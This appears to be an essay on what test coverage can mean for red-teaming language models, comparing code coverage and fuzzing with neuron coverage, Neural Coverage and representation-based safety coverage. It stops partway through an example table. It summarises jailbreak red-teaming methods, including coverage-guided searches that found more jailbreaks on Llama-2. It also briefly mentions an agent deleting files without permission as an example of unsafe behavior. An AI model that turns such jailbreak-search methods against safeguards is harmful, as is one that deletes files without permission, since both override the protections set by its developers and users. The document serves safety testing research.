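# What coverage should mean when testing language models for unsafe behavior

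## What coverage means in software testing

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that a set of tests executes. Programmers have long used it to judge how thoroughly they have tested a program. They use it as a stand-in for the number of undiscovered faults because they cannot measure that number directly.

People who test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have the same difficulty in a worse form. When they find inputs that make a model behave unsafely, they struggle to tell how much of the space of failures they have explored. Whether any measure could help them as code coverage helps programmers depends on why code coverage works and how well.

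### Statements and branches

The Python function below should charge everyone except members a 10 percent fee, but it contains a mistake.

```
def fee(amount, member):
    rate = 100            # should be 10
    if member:
        rate = 0
    return amount * rate / 100
```

A test supplies an input and compares the output with the right answer, and a test suite is a set of tests. Here, the suite has one test, in which a member spends 200 and should pay a fee of 0. The function sets the rate to 100, enters the `if`, sets the rate to 0 and returns 0, so the test passes. Statement coverage, the fraction of executable statements that the suite runs, is four out of four. The test runs the faulty line but doesn't reveal the fault, because a later line overwrites its effect.

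Branch coverage instead counts the outcomes of decisions. The `if` has two outcomes and the suite has produced one of them, so branch coverage is 50 percent. To raise it, the tester has to add a customer who is not a member. That customer should pay 20 on a purchase of 200, but the function returns 200, which exposes the bug.

One stricter measure, modified condition coverage, requires testing every combination of the conditions inside a decision, so a decision with *n* conditions needs 2ⁿ tests, or eight for three conditions. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) note in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* that the aviation standard DO-178B requires something very similar for the most critical aircraft software.

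Tests can achieve full branch coverage and still miss an obvious fault. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, give the example of a small class that stores a number, starting at 0, with one method that adds to the number and another that reports whether it is even. Their test adds 6 and checks that the result is even. This runs every method, statement and branch, but the test would still pass if the adding method were empty, because 0 is also even. They call a method pseudo-tested if tests execute it but none of them fails when its body is deleted. After emptying methods in 14 open-source Java projects, they judged the share of pseudo-tested methods acceptable where the tests exercised small units of code, but not where each test ran a large part of the system.

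### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Coverage can also guide the search for bugs. A fuzzer is a program that generates huge numbers of inputs and runs another program on them to find crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, such as small image files for a program that reads images. It repeatedly picks a file from this collection, changes it at random (flips a bit, deletes a stretch, or splices in a piece of another file), and runs the program on the result while recording which branches execute. If the changed file reaches a branch that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection to change again later. Otherwise it discards the file. Any file that causes a crash goes into a bug report.

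A fuzzer's success comes mostly from its rule for keeping inputs. Suppose the image program checks the first four bytes of a file one after another and rejects the file at the first wrong byte. Pure guessing hits the right four bytes about once in 4.3 billion tries. A fuzzer that keeps each partial success and changes one of the four bytes at random on each try needs an average of 1,024 tries to get the next byte right, or about 4,000 for all four. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) credit coverage guidance with the recent success of such fuzzers and argue that bugs themselves are too rare to guide the search.

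All this rests on facts about ordinary programs that are easy to take for granted. A program has a finite list of statements and branches, and a tool can print that list, so a percentage has a definite denominator. A fault in a line that never runs cannot show itself, so an unexecuted line is a real gap in the testing. And a crash is easy to recognize. Fuzzing teams make it easier still with sanitizers, checks that the compiler inserts and that fail when, for example, the program touches memory it should not. Nobody has to read the output and form an opinion. (Telling bugs apart takes more effort: the experiments of Böhme and his co-authors produced 341,595 bug reports, which software and two engineers boiled down to 235 distinct bugs.)

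### How well coverage tracks faults

Tests cannot find a fault in code they never execute, but executing the code does not guarantee that they will find its faults. How often tests find faults in the code they execute is an empirical question.

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied how a test suite's coverage relates to its ability to catch faults, using five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests, 1,000 of each fixed size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on). They scored each suite by the share of mutants it caught, where a mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change, such as a negated condition. They then compared the ranking of suites by coverage with the ranking by mutants caught, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

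"Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness" compared test suites' coverage with how many mutants (copies of a program with small deliberate faults) they caught. Across suites of all sizes, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites both execute more code and catch more mutants, so size alone could produce such a figure. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was only low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from above 0.8 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to somewhere between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage. The paper recommends using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program, not as a target.

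Researchers have argued about this result ever since. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes himself, object to holding test suite size fixed. Coverage and size rise together, so fixing size removes much of the variation in coverage, and the remaining correlation between coverage and fault detection is bound to look weaker. Developers also don't write tests by drawing a set number at random from a pool.

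Chen and colleagues also describe a statistical problem in studies that score each suite by whether it finds one particular fault. A correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot reach 1, and its maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites find the fault and 0.58 when nine in ten do. In one of their cases, 23 of 6,068 available tests expose the fault. A random tenth of the tests contains at least one of those 23 with probability 1 − 0.9²³, or about 0.91, so even a perfect measure would have a correlation no higher than 0.56. This problem matters less for the 2014 study, which scored suites on thousands of mutants at once. The objection to fixing suite size does apply to that study, and it makes the near-zero figures hard to accept as they stand. But it doesn't make a high coverage percentage evidence that few faults remain.

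*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) is a replication that used real bugs instead of mutants. In it, 11 language models wrote more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a buggy and a repaired version. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired version and failed on the buggy one. Suite size mattered little here, probably because each suite tested a single method and its size depended on what that method needed.

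The value of coverage depended on whether the models had seen the repaired or the buggy code. When they wrote tests from the repaired code, models with higher branch coverage also found more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model configurations. That correlation barely changed when every suite had ten tests, but among suites by the same model it was mostly below 0.2. When the models wrote tests from the buggy code, as anyone looking for an existing bug would have to, coverage was a poor guide in every comparison. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a method that should treat two pieces of text as equal whenever their contents match. The buggy version returned "false" for a pair with the same contents, and the model assumed this was correct and wrote a test that expected "false". The test ran the faulty line, so the line counted as covered even though the test passed and missed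 the bug.

Developers of fuzzers use coverage differently, to decide which of several fuzzers is best. Böhme and colleagues ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, twenty times each, for 23 hours per run. As a fuzzer covered more of a program, it found more bugs, with an average correlation above 0.9. But the ranking of the ten fuzzers by coverage matched their ranking by bugs found only moderately, at about 0.5. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage found fewer bugs in 10 to 20 percent of programs. They suggest this is partly because reaching a line of code is often not enough to expose a bug, since some bugs appear only after a particular sequence of steps.

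Böhme has since revised that reading. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, 2026) split the same benchmark programs into random halves and ranked the fuzzers on each half. The two rankings by bugs agreed at only 0.37, while the two rankings by coverage agreed at 0.84. The coverage ranking on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half at 0.63, better than the bug ranking did. On a second benchmark, built around 138 known bugs, coverage and bugs did about equally well as predictors. So a good part of the earlier disagreement was noise in the bug counts, since bugs are rare events.

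Coverage works for comparing search tools, but it is a much worse measure of the bugs that remain. Böhme and colleagues cite an experiment in which random testing found more than half of the bugs while branch coverage rose only from 90 to 94 percent.

### Language models and red teaming

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights adjusted by training. It reads a text (the prompt) and produces a response piece by piece. Unsafe behavior is whatever the developer or tester has decided the model must not do, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent or, for a model that operates a computer on somebody's behalf, deleting files without permission. Developers train models to refuse such things, and an input that gets around the refusal is a jailbreak. Red teaming is the search for inputs that make a model behave unsafely.

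After each attempt, a judge (a person, a fixed rule or another model) decides whether the response is unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as producing unsafe behavior, so 60 successes in 500 attempts is a rate of 12 percent. The rate depends heavily on what the tester counts as an attempt. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail many times and then work. A prompt that works on average once in 100 tries has a success rate of 1 percent if each try is a separate attempt, but about 63 percent if the tester treats 100 tries as one attempt that succeeds when any of them works.

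A language model most clearly lacks the link between a unit of code and the faults in it. The program that runs a model is short, and a friendly greeting executes nearly all the statements that a successful attack does, so statement coverage is close to 100 percent after the first prompt and useless from then on. The model's behavior comes from its weights, and every response uses a large part of them.

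The nearest substitute for counting lines of code is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. However, *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) found that ordinary images raised a finer-grained version of this measure slightly more than the same number of images designed to fool the network. Testers can also count topics, styles of request or kinds of failure. A failure caused by a line of code stays hidden until a test runs that line, but nobody has a similar guarantee for any of these other units. Prompts are too numerous to serve as units, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 fragments each.

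Recognizing a failure is also harder. A crash is obvious, but a judge has to decide whether a response is unsafe, and judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless responses, a red team that makes 1,000 attempts and never succeeds will still report about 50 successes. A judge can also miss failures that the team did provoke, much as the test that expected "false" missed the bug in the Java method.

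### The four parts of a coverage claim

Anyone who reports coverage for a language model therefore has to define what a programming language already defines in software testing. A coverage claim has four parts: the units, the rule for what counts as reaching one, the total number of units, and the inference drawn from the share of units reached. In statement coverage, the units are executable statements, a test reaches a statement by executing it, and the total comes from the source code. The sound inference is that the test suite cannot have found faults in the statements it missed.

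Suppose a red team reports that it has covered 45 of 50 categories of harm, or 90 percent. Each category, such as fraud or self-harm, includes an endless variety of requests. If one prompt is enough to cover a category, 90 percent is easy to achieve. If the team requires at least 20 prompts, and only 30 categories had that many, the same tests give 60 percent. The percentage also depends on how many categories are on the list. If a colleague adds ten that nobody has tested, coverage under the one-prompt rule drops to 75 percent. The team can conclude that five categories on its original list have not been tested, but not that the other 45 are safe. Evidence from ordinary software, where the units of coverage are far smaller and better defined, doesn't support inferring safety from coverage either.

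The total can also shrink without anybody noticing. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic check that a piece of software had to pass before release. One part of the check ran neither of its two tests because a database was not ready, and another part ran six of its eight. The check counted violations only among the tests that returned a result, found none, and kept passing for about two weeks. Jeon repaired it by comparing the number of tests that ran with the number that should have run, and by adding a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. A red team runs the same risk when it calculates a percentage after dropping prompts that timed out or responses that its judge could not classify.

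Coverage is easy to confuse with other figures that red teams report, such as attack success rate. Suppose two teams work from the same list of ten categories. The first team makes 1,000 attempts, all of them about fraud, and 400 succeed. Its attack success rate is 40 percent and its coverage is 10 percent. The second team makes 100 attempts in each category, and 20 of its 1,000 attempts succeed. Its success rate is 2 percent and its coverage is 100 percent. The success rate measures how well the attacks worked, and a team can raise it by repeating its most effective attack.

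Diversity is how much the tests differ from one another, measured, for instance, by the average distance between pairs of prompts on some similarity scale. It isn't measured against a total set of things to test. The first team could write its fraud prompts in forty languages and score well on diversity while leaving nine categories untested.

The probability of failure is the chance that an input from actual use leads to unsafe behavior. It depends on how often people send each kind of input, whereas coverage counts every unit once. Suppose 90 percent of requests fall into one category, where the model fails once in 1,000 times, and it never fails in the other nine categories. The probability of failure is then 0.09 percent. A team could cover all ten categories with one prompt each and still be unable to estimate that probability, while a large random sample of real requests would give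 a good estimate even if it missed several of the rarer categories. The discovery probability, a third measure, is the chance that the next test reveals a new type of failure, and some software testers estimate it the way ecologists estimate unseen species.

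## Neuron coverage and the evidence against it

Neuron coverage was the first coverage measure designed for neural networks. A neuron is a unit that takes in numbers from the previous layer, combines them using learned weights and outputs a single number, its activation. Researchers hoped that a test suite that activates more neurons would explore more of what the network can do.

Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore. The tool runs an image through several networks that do the same job, such as steering a car, and alters it, for instance by changing the brightness or adding black rectangles. It searches for versions that make the networks disagree and that activate neurons that earlier images did not. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

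### How the measure works

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, use this definition:

NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here T is the test suite, N is the set of neurons, t is a threshold that the tester chooses, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". The activation of neuron n on input x, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within each layer, is out(n, x). Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In the eight image networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested, unaltered images covered on average 86 percent of the neurons with a threshold of 0, 23 percent with 0.2 and 1 percent with 0.75.

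Suppose a language model had just four neurons, A to D, and the tester set the threshold at 0.5. Three prompts produce these activations:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | Newly active | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A request for a soup recipe | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | A, C | 50% |
| 2. A question about how banks detect fraud | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | B | 75% |
| 3. A jailbreak that asks for help with a fraud | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | none | 75% |

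The model answers the first two prompts harmlessly but helps with the fraud on the third. Coverage stays at 75 percent after the third prompt because earlier prompts had already activated A and B. Neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so it doesn't rise when A and B are active together for the first time. Adding a harmless prompt that activates D would raise coverage to 100 percent.

Lei Ma and colleagues proposed finer measures in 2018, in a project called DeepGauge. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, set out the formulas, which come down to this:

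- K-multisection coverage takes the range of activations that each neuron showed on the training data, divides it into k equal sections and reports the share of all k × |N| sections that the suite reaches.
- Boundary coverage looks outside those ranges. Each neuron has one region below its range and one above, and the measure is the share of these 2 × |N| regions that the suite reaches. (Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper ones.)
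- Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one input.
- Top-k neuron patterns is the number of different combinations of top-k neurons, taken across all layers. It is a count and not a percentage.

Some of these would register the third prompt. If each neuron's range ran from 0 to 1 and the tester divided it into ten sections, the prompt would reach three new sections out of 40. If the tester counted patterns of the two most active neurons, A with B would be a new pattern. But almost any new prompt would also register, harmless or not. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, counted such patterns in Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. In one type of layer, 1,500 ordinary prompts produced 1,500 patterns, even though each pattern recorded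 only the most active neuron in each layer. Adding 500 paraphrases of prompts already in the suite produced 495 more. When nearly every prompt counts as new, the measure gives little information beyond the number of prompts.

### Studies of image networks

Li and colleagues criticized the whole approach in a 2019 paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Their evidence came from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Coverage measures divide the space of possible activations into regions, and Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout that space, according to the summary in Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. If a region contains both inputs the network handles correctly and inputs it gets wrong, a tester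 learns little about the rest of the region from one passing test. Dividing the space more finely doesn't help if the smaller regions are also mixed.

Dong and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment. They trained 25 image classifiers on two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small color photographs. They attacked each classifier in three ways and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, which gave them 100 networks, including the originals. For each network they calculated eight coverage measures and several robustness measures, including the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input must change before the network changes its answer. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

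Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, a measure of robustness (Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29). If coverage indicated robustness, the correlation should be positive. The only positive correlation with robustness was a low one, for strong neuron activation coverage on the photographs. Dong and colleagues also compared each network before and after retraining, and networks whose coverage rose more did not become more robust than the others.

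In the first of these results, Dong and colleagues ran the same test suite on every network, so the differences in coverage came from the networks and not from the tests. The result shows that a network whose neurons activate readily is no more robust than one whose neurons don't. But a tester usually has one network and wants to know which of two suites is more thorough, and can't learn that from a correlation across networks. The retraining result is closer to what a tester cares about, but Dong and colleagues point out that retraining can produce what is in effect a different network, whereas fixing a bug in a program leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

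Harel-Canada and colleagues varied the tests by adding a term to two standard methods of generating adversarial examples. The term spreads activation more evenly over the neurons in a layer, so that more of them pass the threshold. By changing the term's weight, they produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each, with different levels of coverage. For each suite, they measured the share of images that the network got wrong, which they treated as the rate of defects found; how natural the images looked, according to two standard scores; and how evenly the network's answers were distributed over the possible classes.

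With eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, they had 64 correlations for each of the three.

| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlations with neuron coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of the answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both of the strong positive correlations with defects came from the same attack on the same network for handwritten digits. The correlation was 0.76 with a threshold of 0.2 and 0.75 with a threshold of 0.5, but −0.67 with a threshold of 0, so a tester's conclusion would have depended on the threshold they picked. The answers became less evenly spread across classes because some classes activate more neurons than others, and a search for higher coverage pushes images toward those classes.

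The defect figures need careful reading because the modified attack had two competing goals, to fool the network and to activate more neurons. Its average success rate at fooling the network fell as the second goal got more weight, from 65 percent with no weight to 35 percent with the largest. Some of the negative correlation therefore probably reflects this competition. That makes the study good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, but weaker evidence about what coverage indicates about a test suite that wasn't built to maximize it. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn researchers against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, but do not call it useless.

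Yan and colleagues studied the use of coverage-guided tests to improve networks. On eight networks and three datasets, they compared tools that search for inputs with higher coverage against attacks that ignore coverage and follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the network's error. They found no consistent link between higher coverage and better accuracy on adversarial examples. The coverage-guided tools found adversarial examples, but they usually altered the images more than the gradient attacks did, often visibly. Yan and colleagues compare this to testing a program with inputs that its documentation rules out. The gradient attacks often fooled the networks without raising coverage.

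Retraining networks on coverage-guided images made them more resistant to such images but not to gradient attacks, while retraining on images from gradient attacks helped only against gradient attacks. So each method found some failures that the other missed.

Yan and colleagues suggest that the analogy with code fails because a network's behavior may depend on the whole pattern of activations, in which case no single neuron corresponds to a piece of functionality as a statement does. A program usually does something new when a statement runs for the first time, but a network may behave much the same after a neuron first crosses a threshold as it did when the neuron was just below it.

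### Diversity and Neural Coverage

Even if neuron coverage is not linked to faults, its defenders could still argue that it tracks the diversity of a test suite. That would be useful because red teams easily accumulate thousands of prompts that are small variations on one another, and they could recognize such a suite by its low coverage.

Yuan, Pang and Wang relied on this idea in 2023 when they proposed a measure called Neural Coverage, or NLC. They had drawn up eight requirements for a coverage measure, and NLC was the only one that met them all. The requirements included treating activations as continuous, accounting for how neurons vary together, and having no threshold or other setting for the tester to choose.

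NLC starts from the variance of each neuron's activation, which is the average squared distance from its mean over the test suite. A neuron that gives nearly the same value for every test has a variance near zero. For each pair of neurons in a layer, NLC also uses the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and near zero when they show no such tendency. For a layer with m neurons, the measure is the average size of all these values, ignoring their signs:

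NLC(layer) = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, so the sum includes both variances and covariances. NLC for the whole network is the total over its layers. A test suite that spreads the activations further apart gets a higher score.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argued in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, that NLC does not qualify as a coverage measure. Two of them had earlier designed a competing measure. Their main objection is that NLC lacks two properties of statement coverage that testers take for granted.

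The first is monotonicity, which means that adding tests to a suite must never lower its coverage. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuron with activations of 10 and −10 on two tests, so its variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, because the new values lie closer to the mean. Similarly, the four-neuron model above has an NLC of 0.056 after the first two prompts, and adding the jailbreak, the only prompt that exposes a failure, lowers it to 0.039.

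Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and proposed processing the tests one at a time and ignoring any that would lower the score. But the measure then loses its second property, order independence, which means that the same tests give the same coverage in whatever order they run. In Kim and colleagues' example, if the tests with 10 and −10 run first, the score reaches 100 and stays there because the other two are ignored. If 5 and −5 run first, the score is 25, and then 10 and −10 raise it to 62.5.

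To see whether this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled two standard sets of test images 20 times and calculated NLC on three networks after each shuffle. On the simpler images, the lowest score was between 0.8 and 4.2 percent below the highest. On ImageNet, a much more varied collection, the gap was between 7.5 and 10.4 percent.

A coverage figure should be monotonic and independent of test order because teams use it to track progress and compare suites. A red team that adds 500 prompts in a week wants to know how much more it has covered. If adding prompts can lower the figure, the team could raise it by deleting prompts, and a low figure might mean either a poor suite or a good suite with many ordinary prompts in it. If the figure depends on order, a 5 percent difference between two teams' suites, or between this month's suite and last month's, might come only from the order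 of the prompts. Neuron coverage and its threshold-based variants avoid both problems because a neuron that has passed the threshold once stays counted. But these two properties are not enough, since the number of tests in a suite also has both and does not measure how thorough the suite is.

NLC also has no upper limit, so it lacks the total that a coverage claim needs. A tester with a score of 3 cannot tell how much remains or when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC might still help to compare suites or guide a search for new inputs, but they found further problems with the formula. Because it adds up the layers' scores, one layer can dominate, and the last layer accounted for more than 89 percent of the total in every network they examined. Two layers can also get the same score even when their neurons are related in quite different ways. They suggest using the determinant of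 the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the activations fill, though they admit that this would not answer the main objections. The determinant would also be zero whenever a suite has fewer tests than the layer has neurons, which would be awkward for large models.

Kim and colleagues also dispute the claim about diversity. Yuan and colleagues had tested their measure on three suites. One contained 10,000 ordinary images, and the other two contained 10,000 and 100,000 near-copies, made by adding noise to 100 of those images picked at random. They assumed that a good measure would score the ordinary images highest, then the 100,000 near-copies, then the 10,000. Kim and colleagues object that the network may respond differently to images that look almost the same to people. They compared the distribution of activations in the full set with the distribution in sets of near-copies.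 When the 100 originals all came from one cluster of similar images, the near-copies differed from the full set almost 200 times as much as when the originals were picked at random. By this comparison, 100 images picked at random can preserve most of the variety that the network responds to, so the ranking that Yuan and colleagues expected is an assumption.

They also object to treating coverage and the power to reveal faults as the same thing. A suite made up entirely of rare cases could find many faults and still leave most ordinary inputs untested. This is a fair point about coverage in general, and it means a measure need not rise with every adversarial example. But it leaves open what a tester should conclude from a high figure.

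### Neuron coverage in language models

A neuron in a language model has a separate activation for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the prompt, so measuring coverage requires choosing which activations to use. Zhou and colleagues use only the activation at the last token, while *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the tokens. Both groups tested Llama-2 with a threshold of 0.25. Zhou and colleagues measured 51 percent coverage in one type of layer and 77 percent in another, using 1,500 prompts. Ren and colleagues measured 97 percent using 5,000 short texts. The different inputs may explain part of the gap, but readers can't interpret the percentages without knowing how each was measured.

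Zhou and colleagues are among the few who have tested coverage measures on jailbreaks. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and added 500 of one of three kinds: paraphrases of the ordinary prompts, harmful requests that safety-trained models usually refuse, or jailbreak prompts built from such requests. They used four models with 125 million to 27 billion weights. They reasoned that a good measure should hardly respond to paraphrases but respond strongly to jailbreaks.

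In the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, jailbreaks raised neuron coverage by an average of 15 percent of its starting value, while paraphrases raised it by 3 percent. In the MLP layers, the other main type, this difference nearly disappeared, and jailbreaks raised coverage by only 3 percent. For Llama-2, jailbreaks raised coverage in the MLP layers by the same amount as plain harmful requests did.

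Zhou and colleagues then trained a small classifier to recognize jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in the attention layer of each block of the model. Its average accuracy was 93.61 percent over three models and six collections of prompts. This is a good result for a detector, but it isn't evidence that neuron coverage measures how thorough a test suite is. The classifier is used to judge whether a single prompt looks like an attack, while a coverage measure should indicate what a whole suite has left out. Coverage also depends on which neurons are active, and the classifier receives only how many.

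It is also unclear whether the rise in coverage is related to failures. Two of the four models, OPT and Pythia, had no safety training, so a jailbreak had no refusals to get around. Coverage still rose, and the 24 percent rise in Pythia's attention layers was larger than the 19 percent rise in Llama-2, which does have safety training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts often contain unusual templates and instructions. If that is the cause, a harmless prompt in an equally unusual format might raise coverage just as much. The experiment includes no such prompts and no separate group of failed jailbreaks. It shows that neuron coverage responds to text unlike the text already in the suite, which gives some support to the claim about diversity but very little to any claim about failures.

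Ren and colleagues made the missing comparison, although for simpler failures. They tested language models trained for tasks such as sorting news stories by topic and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. In the first set, small changes to letters or words left the model's answer the same, as when "How" became "Htow". In the second, similar changes made the answer wrong, as when "medicine" became "medicwne". They added each altered set to the original separately and compared the gains in coverage. Because the altered sets are the same size, the number of tests cannot explain a difference in those gains, as it could in many earlier studies.

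On average, the inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than the harmless noise. (The paper also gives 0.28 percent in one place, and the entries in its results table average about 0.23 percentage points.) In a typical case, noise raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points in models of the type that includes Llama-2, and inputs that caused errors raised it by 22.1, so nearly all of the gain came from adding altered text, whether or not the model got it wrong.

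The average obscures a difference between errors and noise, because some of the measures had little room to rise. In BERT, an older and smaller model, the original texts already brought neuron coverage to 100 percent with a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9 percent with 0.5. With a threshold of 0.75, in models like Llama-2, errors raised coverage by 4.1 points and noise raised it by 1.9. Ren and colleagues also repeated the comparison on five subsamples. Leaving aside NLC, in most cases where coverage still had room to rise, errors raised it more than noise did, by a statistically significant margin. So the measures respond somewhat more to errors than to noise, but the difference is too small for a tester to rely on.

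The measures did much better on diversity. Ren and colleagues followed the design of Yuan and colleagues and built one suite of 5,000 different texts, a second of the same size made of slight variations on a small part of the first, and a third with more of those variations. The measures ranked the three suites as expected in 26 of 33 configurations, where a configuration is one measure with one setting on one model. On translation and summarization, they did so in 18 of 22. Chance alone would produce the expected order about one time in six. Most of the exceptions came from NLC and its order-dependent version, or from neuron coverage with a low threshold. NLC and its order-dependent version ranked the suites as expected in three of six configurations in the first group, and in one of four on translation and summarization.

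Varying the balance between categories gave a similar result. The suites were 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from that category, and 5,000 split evenly between two categories. Coverage increased in that order in 30 of 33 configurations.

These are the strongest results in favor of neuron coverage in language models. Kim and colleagues' objection to the original design applies to the first result, because its design assumes the ranking it tests for. I expect the objection to matter less for test suites as lopsided as these.

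A red team may not need neuron coverage to check how varied its prompts are. It can count the prompts in each category and find near-copies by comparing the texts, without access to the inside of the model.

Ren and colleagues finally used coverage to guide a search, much as a fuzzer does. They started from 1,000 texts and altered them by swapping synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. The abstract puts the gain over random alteration at 4.56 percent and the introduction puts it at 3.35 percent, but only the first figure matches the results table:

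| Search method | Errors found in 10,000 altered texts |
|---|---|
| Random alteration | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The share of texts that caused errors rose from 15.89 to 20.45 percent, which amounts to 29 percent more errors. Neuron coverage alone found 15 more errors than random alteration, a difference well within what chance could produce. The combined search took about 265 seconds. Ren and colleagues list no time for random alteration, so it is unclear whether it would be faster to skip the coverage calculations and try about 2,900 more random texts, which would find as many errors as the combined search at the same success rate.

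Zhou and colleagues found a larger effect in a small trial with jailbreaks on Llama-2. In each of five rounds, another model rewrote the current prompts. One search continued from the rewrite that raised coverage most, and the other from a rewrite picked at random. By the fifth round, the guided search had produced 32 successful jailbreaks and the random search 12. The trial began with only five prompts and tested only one model.

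Both results look better for coverage than those of Harel-Canada and colleagues, who also tried to raise it, and a difference in method may explain why. Harel-Canada and colleagues made raising coverage a goal of each attack, at the expense of fooling the network. The two later searches used coverage only to choose which inputs to build on. Fuzzers use code coverage the same way, and this use doesn't require the percentage to mean anything in itself. But both searches counted successes without sorting them into failure types, so the extra successes could all be versions of the same few failures.

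## Coverage of safety concepts inside the model

Neuron coverage rises with almost any unfamiliar text, harmful or not, because it counts every neuron equally. One fix is to count only internal activity related to safety. Single neurons are awkward units for this because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. But researchers have found that many ideas correspond to directions in a model's activations. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons' activations, and its value tends to be high when a text involves a particular idea, such as deception. An internal concept is a direction of this kind, and a tester could count how many safety-related concepts a test suite activates.

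Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, turned this idea into six coverage measures for safety testing. The name stands for Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria.

### How RACC finds and counts directions

The tester first collects a calibration set, by default 100 harmful prompts spread evenly over the categories of harm that matter to them. The model reads each prompt, and the tester records its activations in a middle layer as a list of several thousand numbers. (Wei and colleagues do this separately for four neighboring layers and average the resulting coverage.)

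The tester then applies principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize long lists of numbers. The tester subtracts the average of the 100 lists from each list and finds the direction along which they differ most. Each later direction is the one with the most variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. RACC keeps the first 64 directions.

Every test prompt x then gets a score on each direction j:

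f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ₀)

Here h(x) is the list of activations for the prompt, μ₀ is the average over the calibration set, and v_j is the direction, scaled to length 1. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For example, if there are only two neurons, the average is (4, 2) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). For a prompt with activations (10, 7), subtracting the average gives (6, 5), so the score is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.6.

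Safety Feature Coverage, the simplest of the six measures, is the share of directions on which at least one prompt in the test suite T scores above a threshold ε, which is 5 by default:

SFC(T) = |{j ∈ F : f_j(x) > ε for at least one x ∈ T}| / |F|

F is the set of directions. The formula is the one for neuron coverage with directions in place of neurons.

Pairwise Concept Coverage looks at combinations. It is the share of all pairs of directions on which a single prompt scores above a lower threshold, ε′, of 2.5:

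PCC(T) = |{(i, j) : i < j, and f_i(x) > ε′ and f_j(x) > ε′ for at least one x ∈ T}| / (n(n − 1)/2)

With n = 64 directions there are 2,016 pairs. The example below has four directions and so six pairs, and its scores are invented.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Directions covered so far | Pairs covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
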